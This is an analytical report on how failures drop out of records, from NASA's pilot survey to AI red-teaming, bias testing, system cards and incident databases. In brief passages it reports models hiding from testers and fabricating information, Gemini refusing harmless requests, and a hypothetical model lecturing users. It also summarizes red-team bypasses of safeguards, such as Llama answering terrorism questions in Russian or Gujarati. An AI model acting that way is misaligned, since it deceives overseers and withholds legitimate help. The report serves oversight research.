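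Within days of the story, NASA's administrator reversed the decision. Griffin (2007), in *Statement of Michael D. Griffin*, told a congressional committee that he disagreed with the wording of the refusal and regretted any impression that NASA had put commercial interests ahead of safety. He said NASA had withheld the data because its researchers' description suggested they contained confidential commercial information, which the law requires NASA to protect. He promised to release everything that did not contain such information or put pilots' anonymity at risk, along with a warning that nobody had verified the method. Committee members called the original refusal "troubling" and "unconvincing", according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Committee Members to NASA* (2007).

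NASA may have sincerely doubted the data, but its doubts don't justify the refusal, because NASA could have published the data with a warning from the start. By the time it refused, the promise of anonymity had already led thousands of pilots to describe what they saw. But protecting the people who report a problem does not oblige an institution to publish what they report. An AI developer could also let testers report anonymously and then keep the results to itself.

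In 2009, the FAA proposed a similar restriction, which would have limited public access to its records of bird strikes. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, objected that this would prevent independent researchers from making valid comparisons among airports, according to Nolan Law Group's *Proposal To Keep Data On Bird Strikes Secret Rebuffed* (2020). Public interest was high because geese had disabled both engines of an airliner that January and forced it to land in the Hudson River. The FAA released the records, which listed about 89,000 collisions with birds and other animals since 1990, according to Flying's *FAA's Bird-Strike Data Released*.

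### What NASA released

NASA published the survey data on New Year's Eve 2007, in more than 16,000 pages that SpaceNews described as hard to decipher. NASA had grouped the interviews by year, moved rare events into separate tables and replaced unusually high answers with the next highest. It had also separated pilots' answers from the number of flights they had made, so outsiders could not calculate rates per flight.

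A second release, in September 2008, restored the high answers and grouped the number of flights into broad bands. But it contained a separate file for each kind of event, with the pilots in a different order in each file, so nobody could check whether a pilot who gave one strange answer had given others.

Removing some detail was a reasonable way to protect pilots. But an independent review that NASA commissioned, the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), concluded that grouping the interviews by year was much too coarse and that NASA could have published more tables without risking anyone's confidentiality. GAO noted that other agencies had found ways to share sensitive data with suitable researchers.

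NASA published the data without an analysis of its own. After the Associated Press story, it had told the survey team not to analyze the data or write a report, saying that a report could not get through its review process by the end of the year.

### Whether the survey was right

Griffin had a serious argument against the survey's figures. They implied that engines failed four times as often as official records showed, and he thought the survey was more likely to be wrong than the records. Engine failures are hard to hide, so such a large gap is a reason to doubt the survey's other results too.

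The National Research Council found many answers that could not be right. Its chapter *An Assessment of the Utility of NAOMS Data* reports that 161 pilots described 541 landings without clearance, but four of them accounted for 363 of those landings. One pilot claimed 303 in a period when they had made fewer than 14 flights. Either the pilot or the person typing in the answer had made a mistake, and nobody had corrected it.

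The comparison between 909 landings and 530 ASRS reports may therefore be worthless. Excluding those four pilots cuts the number of landings in the survey by two-thirds. If the estimate of 909 fell by the same proportion, it would be about 300, well below the 530 that ASRS recorded. However, the four answers may not have affected the estimate, because the survey's contractor removed some doubtful responses before analyzing the data and the estimate covered only the first part of the survey.

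Double counting may also have inflated the survey's total for near collisions. Each one involves two aircraft, so a survey that counted it once for each aircraft would find twice as many as the official records, even if those records were complete. It is unclear from the news story whether the survey team corrected for this.

The reviewers disagreed about how much of the survey was usable. GAO considered it well designed and called it "a successful proof of concept", though it found problems with the sample and the data entry. The National Research Council agreed that surveys could measure such events, but advised against using the public data to estimate either rates or trends. A later analysis of nearly 20,000 airline pilots' answers concluded that the survey could reliably detect changes over time. It compared periods shorter than a year, which was impossible with the public files.

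### Using a confidential survey as an independent count

A survey that overstates how often something happens can still show whether it is becoming more common. If pilots always report k times the true rate, the change from one year to the next is

(k × R₂) / (k × R₁) = R₂ / R₁

The error cancels out as long as k stays the same. But k might change, for instance if the attacks of September 11, 2001 made pilots more alert to trouble in the cabin. Even if k is constant, estimating a capture rate still requires the true number of events.

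Some of the survey's faults had simple remedies. Interviewers could have questioned any pilot who claimed hundreds of events, and asked pilots to check their logbooks. The National Research Council also recommended asking about some events that other sources already counted, which the survey team had seen no point in doing. Comparing those answers with existing records helps show how far to trust the rest. If a survey's count of engine failures matches the records, for example, a high figure for fatigue is easier to believe.

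Haslbeck and colleagues recommend that airlines regularly survey their staff anonymously, as a check on their reporting systems. These surveys can reveal events that pilots noticed but were too afraid or too busy to report. They would still miss cases where a pilot dozed off without realizing it, and would undercount anything that pilots don't want to admit even anonymously.

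## How model failures drop out during red-teaming and evaluation

Many AI failures appear only if somebody asks the right question, so testers can't report the ones their prompts never reveal. Testers choose what to test, write prompts, judge the answers, rate how serious each fault is and write it up. Managers and lawyers may then review the entry. A politically sensitive failure could drop out at any of these steps because someone fears for a reputation, or because of an ordinary constraint such as a short deadline. Direct evidence for either cause is scarce, since no developer appears to have published a count of the failures its testers saw but left out.

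A hypothetical case shows how a failure could go unrecorded. A tester at an AI developer asks a model for the main criticisms of Christianity, and the model lists and explains six. When the tester asks the same about Islam, the model lists two and adds a lecture about respecting other people's beliefs. Critics on the right could use a record of this as proof that the company shields Islam. If the model had favored Christianity, critics on the left could have used the record just as easily. The tester may also worry about seeming to have a grudge against Muslims.

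### Choosing what to test

The head of a safety team might leave religion off the test plan because any result could cause an argument, and because nobody blames a team for missing something outside its brief.

A shortage of time would produce the same gap. A team with two weeks will test questions about nerve gas first and may never get to religion. Contracts also narrow the scope. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and used more than 6,500 requests to test the model's safeguards, all on a set of computer-security tasks. A tester at the firm who came across the two answers about religion could have accurately labeled them "out of scope".

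No published study appears to trace a political topic's absence from testing to fear. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from interviews with technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into products. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that these workers struggled to get attention in companies centered on product launches and could not easily express ethics in the metrics that managers reward. They also took serious personal risks when they raised ethical problems, especially if they came from marginalized backgrounds. But launch deadlines and a preference for metrics would keep religion out of a test plan even if everyone felt safe.

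Fear would be a more plausible explanation if the same developer tested equally vague faults, such as an irritating tone. Outsiders would struggle to check this because developers keep changing their tests. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced its test of influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to manipulate opinion with tactics such as fake accounts. The new test covers subtler manipulation and counts partial help as a failure. It looks like an improvement, but nobody can compare its scores directly with the old ones.

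### Writing the prompts

Even if the test plan covers religion, a tester still has to write the matching requests for the worst things about Islam and about Christianity. Prompts usually stay in the log, and the request about Islam could look bad next to the tester's name, particularly if someone quotes it without the one about Christianity. The tester's safest choice is a bland prompt, which the model will probably answer well.

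Testers may also avoid such prompts because they are unpleasant to write. Pendse and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red-teaming can damage testers' mental health because they have to play malicious people. They do not measure whether testers hold back findings.

Some testers do write provocative prompts when their task requires it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) gives examples that include a question about why so many young women are "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse and another about "racist border militarization".

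Chance can hide the failure from a tester who isn't avoiding anything. Suppose the model lectures the user in 30% of its answers about Islam and 10% of its answers about Christianity. If the tester tries one pair of questions, there are three possible results:

- The model lectures only about Islam (0.3 × 0.9 = 27%).
- It lectures only about Christianity (0.7 × 0.1 = 7%).
- It treats both the same, with two lectures or none (66%).

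So two in three testers who ran a single pair would see no difference, and a few would see a difference in the wrong direction. After 20 pairs, a tester could expect about six lectures about Islam and two about Christianity. A tester who stops after one pair may be short of time. But lack of time is a poor explanation if the same tester reruns a strange answer about arithmetic five times and one about religion only once.

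### Judging the answers

Raters may disagree about whether the two answers show bias. One may see a double standard, another may think the model was right to be careful about a minority that faces hostility, and a third may think it just gave a shorter answer. Raters' own politics affect such judgments. Sap and colleagues (2022) found in *Annotators with Attitudes* that more conservative raters were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic, but more likely to call African American English toxic.

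Companies often deal with disagreement by taking a majority vote, which can remove a contested failure without anyone being afraid. If a share s of all raters would see a fault in an answer, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen raters see it is

3s² − 2s³

| Share of raters who see a fault | Chance that a panel of three records it |
|---|---|
| 90% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 22% |
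| 10% | 3% |

If 90% of raters would notice a wrong date and 30% would see bias in the answers about religion, the panel would record the wrong date more than four times as often as the bias. If most of that 30% are conservatives, or most are Muslims, the vote discards the opinion of the group that the answers affect, though you could argue that something only 30% of people object to isn't a failure.

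Raters' fear could produce the same numbers. A rater on a short contract might choose "no issue" to avoid an argument. If the company ranks raters by how often they agree with each other, raters also have a reason to guess what the others will choose. Comparing anonymous and named ratings of political content could help separate fear from honest disagreement, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

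Published agreement rates can look more reassuring than they should because raters can agree by chance. In Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), human raters in a test of paired political answers agreed 85% of the time. Two raters who each passed 90% of the pairs at random would agree on about 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). The human raters' actual pass rate may have been different, but the example shows that 85% agreement is not necessarily near-consensus.

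### Rating severity

Our tester decides that the answers are biased and now has to rate how serious the bias is. Many severity scales suit physical or technical harm better than political bias. For example, Anthropic rates a trick for getting round its models' cybersecurity safeguards by how much an attacker gains, how many tasks the trick works on, and how easy it is to discover and to use in an attack. These criteria make sense for hacking, but a lopsided answer about religion would score close to zero on a similar scale. A developer that used one such scale for everything would file the answer as "low severity".

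Testers may also underrate a fault because they see it only once. Lecturing a user once does little harm, but a popular model might give the same lecture thousands of times a day.

A tester who is afraid to report a failure can log it as "low severity". This protects the tester from being accused of hiding the failure, but makes it unlikely that anyone will read the entry. *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Tamme et al., 2026) provides some evidence that people hedge in this way. It studied a management consulting firm where staff filled in a short survey and then discussed the same subjects with an AI interviewer. In 20% to 41% of 44 sessions, depending on what counts as a favorable rating, staff gave a good rating and later voiced a substantial concern. They also softened their concerns and deflected responsibility. These people were rating their workplace, not a model, and some may have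 remembered the problem only when they began to talk. Still, anyone auditing a test log should read the comments attached to low-severity entries.

A developer can also err by recording too many failures, as Anthropic's own grading shows. The Fable 5.1 card says that one set of harmful requests was graded conservatively on purpose, to reveal more kinds of failure. The graders failed some answers for giving practical details about illegal drugs, even where the answers discouraged drug use. As a result, the new model looked slightly worse than the previous release, with harmless answers to 94.7% of the requests compared with 96.3%. A company that wanted only flattering results would not grade this way. But few people will accuse Anthropic of partisanship for being strict about drugs, so this doesn't show how it would grade the answers about religion.

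### Writing the log entry

A tester who finds that a model criticizes Christianity more fully than Islam could report it in those words or as "Inconsistent length of answers on religious topics". Both descriptions are true, but the second is less likely to cause trouble or to turn up in a search for "bias". Some testers would choose it out of caution, others because the form asks for a short technical description.

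A tester could tell a colleague about a politically sensitive failure without logging it. No developer seems to have published an audit comparing saved test conversations with the failure log, so most of the available evidence comes from asking workers whether they keep quiet about problems.

### What surveys of AI workers show

In October 2026, the communications firm Movchan Agency released a survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 54% said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing shares in their company.

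To apply the 82% to the whole industry, a reader would need to know how many people answered the survey and how the agency found them. People who already worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about it, and 72% of the respondents said they would support a pause in AI capability. A communications agency also benefits from a figure that journalists will repeat.

The question is also too broad to show much about political failures. It groups safety with capability and accuracy and does not ask about political topics separately, so a person who kept quiet about a slow model counts the same as one who kept quiet about bias. Someone who says nothing in a meeting may also report the problem in a ticket later.

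Even if the figure is right, AI workers may not be unusual. In 2003 interviews with workers in other industries, Milliken and colleagues found that 85% had kept quiet at least once. The questions and samples differ too much for a close comparison, but a figure around 80% may mostly reflect how common this is in any job.

HRreview's *Workers ‘staying silent’ over harmful AI errors for fear of retaliation* reports on a survey by Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. In the survey, 28% of employees said they had seen AI at work produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. Three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behavior internally because they feared retaliation. The respondents use AI in their jobs and do not test it for a developer.

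Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) describes the sample for a Writer survey from April 2026, probably the same one. It covered 2,400 office workers in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe, half of them senior executives. Among employees, 29% admitted to sabotaging their company's AI plans, in some cases by doing poor work to make the AI look bad. Employees with that motive have a reason to report every fault, so a company could have both frightened employees who report too little and resentful ones who report too much.

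Some employees of the leading developers do speak up about safety. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described open debate inside both companies about whether to release their strongest models, or even to train new ones. David Robinson, a safety worker who left OpenAI, called its culture "broken" in *The Atlantic*, according to 630 KHOW's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026).

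These people were discussing the danger of powerful AI in general, a respectable worry at both companies and one their chief executives share. Robinson spoke out when leaving, and at least some of the employees who spoke to Mills did so anonymously, so they may still have been afraid of something. We can't tell from this whether the same people would log a model's embarrassing answer about Islam.

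A more useful survey would ask AI testers the questions that Haslbeck and colleagues asked pilots. If it found that testers had logged, for example, 80% of the invented facts they noticed but only 30% of the slanted answers, it would at least show a gap to explain.

### Review by managers

Once the entry exists, somebody has to decide what to do with it. A manager who wants it gone doesn't need to delete it. Each of three ordinary labels would be enough:

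| Label | Honest reason for using it | Reason for suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | The project covers other risks | The team accepts unplanned findings on other subjects |
| Low severity | One pair of answers does little harm | Equally minor faults on neutral subjects get a higher rating |
| Duplicate | An older ticket describes the same fault | The older ticket does not mention unequal treatment |

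"Duplicate" may be the hardest to catch because merging tickets is good practice. Suppose a manager merges the tester's entry into an older ticket called "Too cautious about religion". Engineers then make the model less cautious, and the share of answers that lecture the user falls from 30% to 10% for Islam and from 10% to 2% for Christianity. The average falls from 20% to 6%, so the engineers reasonably close the ticket. But the model is now five times as likely to lecture the user about Islam as about Christianity, up from three times, and no open ticket covers the disparity.

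The Fable 5.1 card gives an example of review changing what counts as a failure, though in cybersecurity. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks in the model's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that the model had helped only with requests that company policy allows. In four of the sessions, the testers eventually reached their goal with help from a second, less capable model.

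Anthropic may be right, since any policy has to set limits and testers will look for ways around them. It also published the disagreement, so readers can judge for themselves. By contrast, a manager who marks an internal ticket "permitted behavior" normally doesn't have to explain the decision to anyone.

### What lawyers may want to keep out of writing

Lawyers see a red-teaming log as potential evidence, because if a customer sues or a regulator investigates, a tester's entry can prove that the company knew about a fault and when it found out. Such an entry is most awkward for a company that has told customers its model is neutral.

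In 2026, American developers had a new reason to think about what they put in writing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. These reports do not show that anyone at either company began to write less down.

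An antitrust case offers better evidence that legal risk can lead a technology company to keep fewer records. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He noted that Google had trained employees to avoid certain words and had let most internal chats disappear after 24 hours. He wrote that he was taken aback by how far the company went "to avoid creating a paper trail for regulators and litigants". Nobody has shown that Google treated AI test results the same way.

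Legal risk also gives companies reasons to keep records. Once an investigation begins, destroying relevant documents can be a crime. A company may look negligent if it never tested for an obvious fault, but it can use its logs to show that it took care to find and fix one.

Legal risk alone doesn't explain why political failures in particular would go unrecorded. A log entry about nerve gas could do a company far more damage in court than one about religion, so if lawyers discourage record-keeping, both kinds of entry should become rarer. Federal contracts are an exception because they single out bias. The civilian contract clause requires suppliers to report increases in bias, which could discourage before-and-after tests because a supplier can't report an increase it never measured, though the government may also run its own tests.

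Restrictions on public speech may add to the caution, though they don't stop anyone from filing an internal ticket. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that staff at Google DeepMind in London object to legally binding limits on what they may say in public.

### Google's image generator

Google's Gemini produced the best-known politically sensitive failure to get past a developer's tests. It drew the Founding Fathers and German soldiers from 1943 as people of color, and it often refused to draw white people. Google stopped it from making images of people in February 2024 and began to restore the feature that August.

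Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained the failure in a company blog post. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, a picture of a football player, but the tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, said in March that the failure was "mostly due to just not thorough testing". Chief executive Sundar Pichai promised better evaluations and red-teaming.

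This account is consistent with an innocent mistake in writing the tests. If testers mainly checked whether pictures of doctors and football players showed enough variety, the model would have passed, and a picture of a varied group of wartime German soldiers would have passed the same check. To catch the error, a tester had to ask for a historical scene and expect a different result.

A Google employee might also have kept quiet for fear of losing their job. In 2017 the company fired James Damore, an engineer who had written a memo criticizing its diversity policies. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, left after a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Employees on either side of politics therefore had an example of a colleague whose job had ended after raising an objection.

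Neither case shows what the Gemini testers saw or felt. The most specific claim about them came from *Google's Culture of Fear* (2024) in Pirate Wires, an outlet hostile to diversity programs. It cited unnamed people close to the project who said the Gemini team was warned about the problem before launch. If they were right, somebody spoke up and the warning went unheeded, perhaps because managers disagreed or were in a hurry. That would suggest bad management more than testers' silence. Google has not published the test logs, so outsiders can't tell whether nobody saw the problem, somebody saw it and kept quiet, or somebody reported it and managers launched anyway.

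### Published tests of political bias

Developers sometimes look for political failures and publish the results. OpenAI released a test of political bias in October 2025, and Anthropic released one in November.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, on 100 topics | 1,350 pairs, on 150 topics |
| What the grader judges | One answer at a time | Two answers to requests from opposing sides |
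| Faults it looks for | Dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving the model's own opinion, one-sided coverage, refusals | Unequal help, missing counterarguments, refusals |
| Main grader | OpenAI's GPT-5 thinking | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Main focus | US English | US politics |

OpenAI rated its models' answers for bias from 0 (none) to 1. It reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, whose worst-case scores were 0.138 and 0.107. It also reported that the models showed moderate bias when prompts were emotionally charged, and more bias when those prompts were liberal than when they were conservative.

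Anthropic rated its own Claude Opus 4.1 (95%) and Sonnet 4.5 (94%) for even-handedness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and xAI's Grok 4 (96%) scored slightly higher, while GPT-5 (89%) and Meta's Llama 4 (66%) scored lower. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions so others can repeat the test.

These results show that developers sometimes record political bias. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards*, published in April 2026, gives newer scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. A system card that Anthropic published in June 2026 also has sections on political bias and election integrity. Both companies also sought outside opinions. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes feedback sessions with civil society groups from across the political spectrum. Anthropic's April update names three outside organizations that are helping the company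 review how its models handle free expression, including political conversations.

Politics can encourage such tests as well as discourage them. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) connects OpenAI's results with the July 2025 order against "woke AI", and Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic highlighted its neutrality as the administration's campaign intensified. A company that wants federal customers has a reason to publish a good score. The order can't be the only reason for publishing, because Anthropic had reported political bias assessments with its models since February 2025.

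Political failures are easiest to record in a planned test, because the company has asked for the test, a team shares the responsibility, and a model does the grading. A tester who notices a failure in answers about religion while working on something else has none of that protection. A developer could therefore publish an excellent bias test and still have no record of most of the political failures its staff find by accident.

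### What a bias score can leave out

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. Most of those answers had nothing to do with politics. If a share s of all answers are political and a share b of the political answers are biased, the published figure is

s × b

Suppose 0.01% of all answers were politically biased. If 1% of all answers were political, then 1% of those political answers would be biased. If only 0.1% were political, 10% of them would be biased. In either case, a billion answers would include 100,000 biased ones.

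Averages can hide a bad result on one subject. Anthropic's 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics, an average of nine per topic, and every pair counts equally. A model that failed all nine pairs on immigration would lose only two-thirds of a percentage point. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not weight topics by their importance to the public. The even-handedness score also does not show which side the failures hurt. If 5% of pairs (about 68) fail, the score is the same whether the failures are evenly split or all hurt Republicans.

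The choice of test setting can also hide failures. OpenAI left web search out of its test because separate systems find and select the sources, so the test would miss a neutrally written answer based on one-sided articles. Anthropic looked only at single replies, so its test would miss a model that gradually gives way to a persistent user. Anthropic also gave Claude the standing instructions used on its website but gave GPT-5 and Gemini none, and it warns that such instructions can noticeably change the results.

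Asking users whether a model is biased can give a different result from a developer's own grader. Harrison (2025) describes research by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two colleagues in which both Republicans and Democrats thought popular models leaned left on contentious topics. These perceptions don't prove bias, since an accurate answer can still annoy people, but a developer that reports only its own grader's scores leaves out what users notice.

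Both companies used one of their own models as the main grader. Anthropic checked its results with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the even-handedness of 92% of answer pairs. That was a higher rate of agreement than human raters reached, but two models trained on similar text may miss the same failures.

The graders also disagreed about even-handedness. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A polite lecture about respecting other people's beliefs could be such an answer. Whether the record shows the tester's finding as a failure may then depend on which model the developer chose as the grader.

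## Which failures reach system cards, incident databases and regulators

Once a failure is in a developer's log, the public will hear of it only if the developer publishes it, a journalist finds out or a law requires a report. Developers decide what they publish, and former staff of several institutions have accused them of withholding or softening embarrassing findings.

### Disputes over unpublished findings

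In 2020 Google began asking researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing topics on a written list of sensitive subjects, such as the categorization of people by race, gender or political affiliation, according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). VOA Learning English reported that the list also included China, Iran, Israel, religion and bias in Google's own services, along with less political subjects such as home security.

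In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to show its technology in a negative light. One paper was about content recommendation systems like YouTube's. According to Hasnain's extract from the Reuters story, a draft mentioned "discriminatory or otherwise unfair results" and political polarization, but the published version was more positive. A senior manager had told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding the real challenges.

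Google declined to comment for Dave and Dastin's Reuters story. According to one of the company's internal pages, "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. The recommendation paper is about failures of AI systems, but in general terms. Three cases can't show how many findings the review removed, or whether it removed more from papers about religion than from papers about home security.

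Google has since become worried about different wording. Woo reports in *Google Strips DEI Language From Some Internal Research Studies* that employees told colleagues doing user research for Google's devices to remove language about diversity, equity and inclusion or lock access to their documents. The report relies on one person's account and doesn't concern tests of AI models.

Three former Google DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the company was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or show Gemini's weaknesses compared with rival models, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). This commercial motive for withholding failures applies to any weakness in a model, political or not.

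The best-documented case of unpublished model failures involves the US government. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI products at a security conference in Virginia, in an exercise linked to a NIST testing program. They found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards. Meta's Llama model, for instance, gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian or Gujarati.

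The report on the exercise was never published. *Wired* revealed this in August 2025, and The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarizes the story. Several people familiar with the matter said the report was withheld to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. In a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), a participant confirms that the report was never published, notes that this was in January 2025 and invites readers to draw their own conclusions.

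Fear of the new administration may not be the whole explanation. A former NIST employee said releasing similar studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. Officials could also have had a security reason to withhold 139 working attacks on commercial products, though that would better justify removing the details than withholding the whole report.

NIST did publish a report on a related pilot in November 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues. Two of its three test scenarios involved meal planning and TV spoilers, which are unlikely to cause political controversy. This fits the political explanation. But the report mainly describes a method and contains less that could help an attacker, which could also explain why NIST published it.

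Most of the examples in The Decoder's account weren't politically sensitive. But the testers had sorted their findings with a NIST framework whose categories include harmful bias, and one participant suspected that resistance to diversity topics had blocked the report. If so, many neutral failures went unpublished because the report also covered a few sensitive categories. The organizers later published a short description of the exercise, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues' *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025). It does not list the 139 findings, and it identifies the agency only as "an undisclosed U.S. government partner".

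The allegations against Meta concern research on users of its virtual reality headsets, so they show only how a company might lose findings about its models. In *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), a former researcher told a Senate subcommittee that lawyers had to approve plans, data and reports at every stage. One of his studies found that 44% of users had experienced some form of harm in the previous three weeks. He said Meta then removed questions about psychological and emotional harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. He also said Meta had told him to erase evidence that children in Germany had faced demands for sex acts.

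Meta's internal rules applied to "sensitive" topics, including children, gender, race and harassment, according to AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025). A letter from the Office of Senator Blackburn cites guidance barring researchers from asking teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image. If researchers never asked those questions, there would be no answers for an auditor to find.

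Meta called the allegations a "predetermined and false narrative" based on selected examples, and said it had no blanket ban on research about children under 13. Cayce Savage, another former researcher, told senators in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025) that Meta's response was untruthful. Meta could have removed the most important questions without a blanket ban. Some bad news stayed on record, since the whistleblowers' documents contain repeated warnings from employees that young children were using the headsets.

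The dispute at OpenAI was about economic research on AI's effect on jobs, not faults in a model. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September 2025, wrote in a farewell message that his team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). The team's head reported to the executive in charge of global affairs, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded the team's work. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should still talk about hard subjects but was expected to "take agency for the outcomes".

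In September 2026, OpenAI described cases of its models fabricating information and hiding from testers, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. It added that it did not think the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI was willing to look bad by publishing this, but doing so did not put it on one side of a partisan argument.

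### What system cards report about bias

Developers mostly decide what their system cards cover. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, but it doesn't require them to publish results on discrimination or political slant.

A common test of bias in these cards is BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes that Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. A question might describe two nurses, one from Lagos and one from Leeds, who were on duty when some money disappeared, and then ask who took it. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. Other versions identify the thief, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by never accusing anyone.

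OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 included results from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, but the company published its test of political bias separately two months later. Anthropic has covered both kinds of bias in its system cards. Someone who compared only the two companies' cards might think that OpenAI had not tested for political bias.

Stereotype tests and political tests also detect different failures. A model could correctly identify the nurse in every stereotype question and still explain six criticisms of Christianity but only two of Islam. Anthropic's paired political requests are better suited to finding that kind of unequal treatment.

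Some system cards are published late. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over its delayed safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). The delay held up the findings on every subject, so it isn't evidence that the company was especially reluctant to publish political ones.

### How incident databases find their cases

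Incident databases can include failures that developers would rather not discuss, but they depend heavily on the press.

| Record | Where its cases come from | What counts as an incident |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News reports, many of which the public submits | Alleged harm or near harm |
| AIAAIC repository | Public submissions, which editors filter | A sudden event that "becomes public" and causes or could cause harm |
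| OECD monitor | Software that searches the news | Actual harm |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Entries in the AI Incident Database | Same as the AI Incident Database |

The definition used by AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), which Sidhu and colleagues quote, excludes any failure that stays private. The other databases do not have this rule, but their reliance on news has much the same effect. If a tester logs a slanted answer and an engineer fixes it before release, it will normally appear in none of these databases.

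The MIT tracker uses a language model to label each incident by type of harm and severity. Its categories come from a list of AI risks with seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domains include discrimination and toxicity, misinformation, and malicious use, but none is specifically for political bias. A chatbot's slanted answers about an election could therefore fall under several headings.

More than a third of recorded incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer, according to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026). Reports of a scam on Facebook, for example, usually name Meta but not the company whose tool made the fake video. These gaps make it hard to say which developer is responsible for the largest share of incidents, just as missing data on suspects' ethnicity in British police records makes it hard to say which ethnic group is responsible for the largest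 share of crimes.

Editors of the AI Incident Database combine articles about the same event into one entry, so the number of articles and the number of incidents can be very different. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, give both for the whole database up to October 2025 and for two kinds of incident over slightly different periods:

| | Articles and other reports | Incidents | Reports per incident |
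|---|---|---|---|
| Whole database | 5,300 | 1,200 | 4.4 |
| Self-driving vehicles | 565 | 75 | 7.5 |
| Deepfakes | 1,114 | 296 | 3.8 |

Deepfakes look twice as common as failures of self-driving vehicles when counted by reports, and four times as common when counted by incidents.

Combining articles does not remove all of the bias, because an event that gets more coverage is more likely to have an entry in the first place. Suppose there is a chance q that somebody submits any given article. If an event has n articles, and people submit them independently, the chance that it gets an entry is

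1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 10%, an event with one article has a 10% chance of an entry. With seven articles the chance is 52%, and with 50 it is over 99%. An event that no journalist covers cannot get an entry this way. Whether a political failure is recorded can therefore depend almost entirely on whether it causes a scandal.

The database's coverage also depends on what contributors choose to submit. Most of its top contributors come from civil society, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). If they follow discrimination more closely than bias against conservatives, or the reverse, the database's records will have the same imbalance.

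### Checking press reports against official ones

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days, which provides an independent count to compare with incident databases. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AI Incident Database's entries from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four self-driving incidents in any month, while the state had up to 22 collisions.

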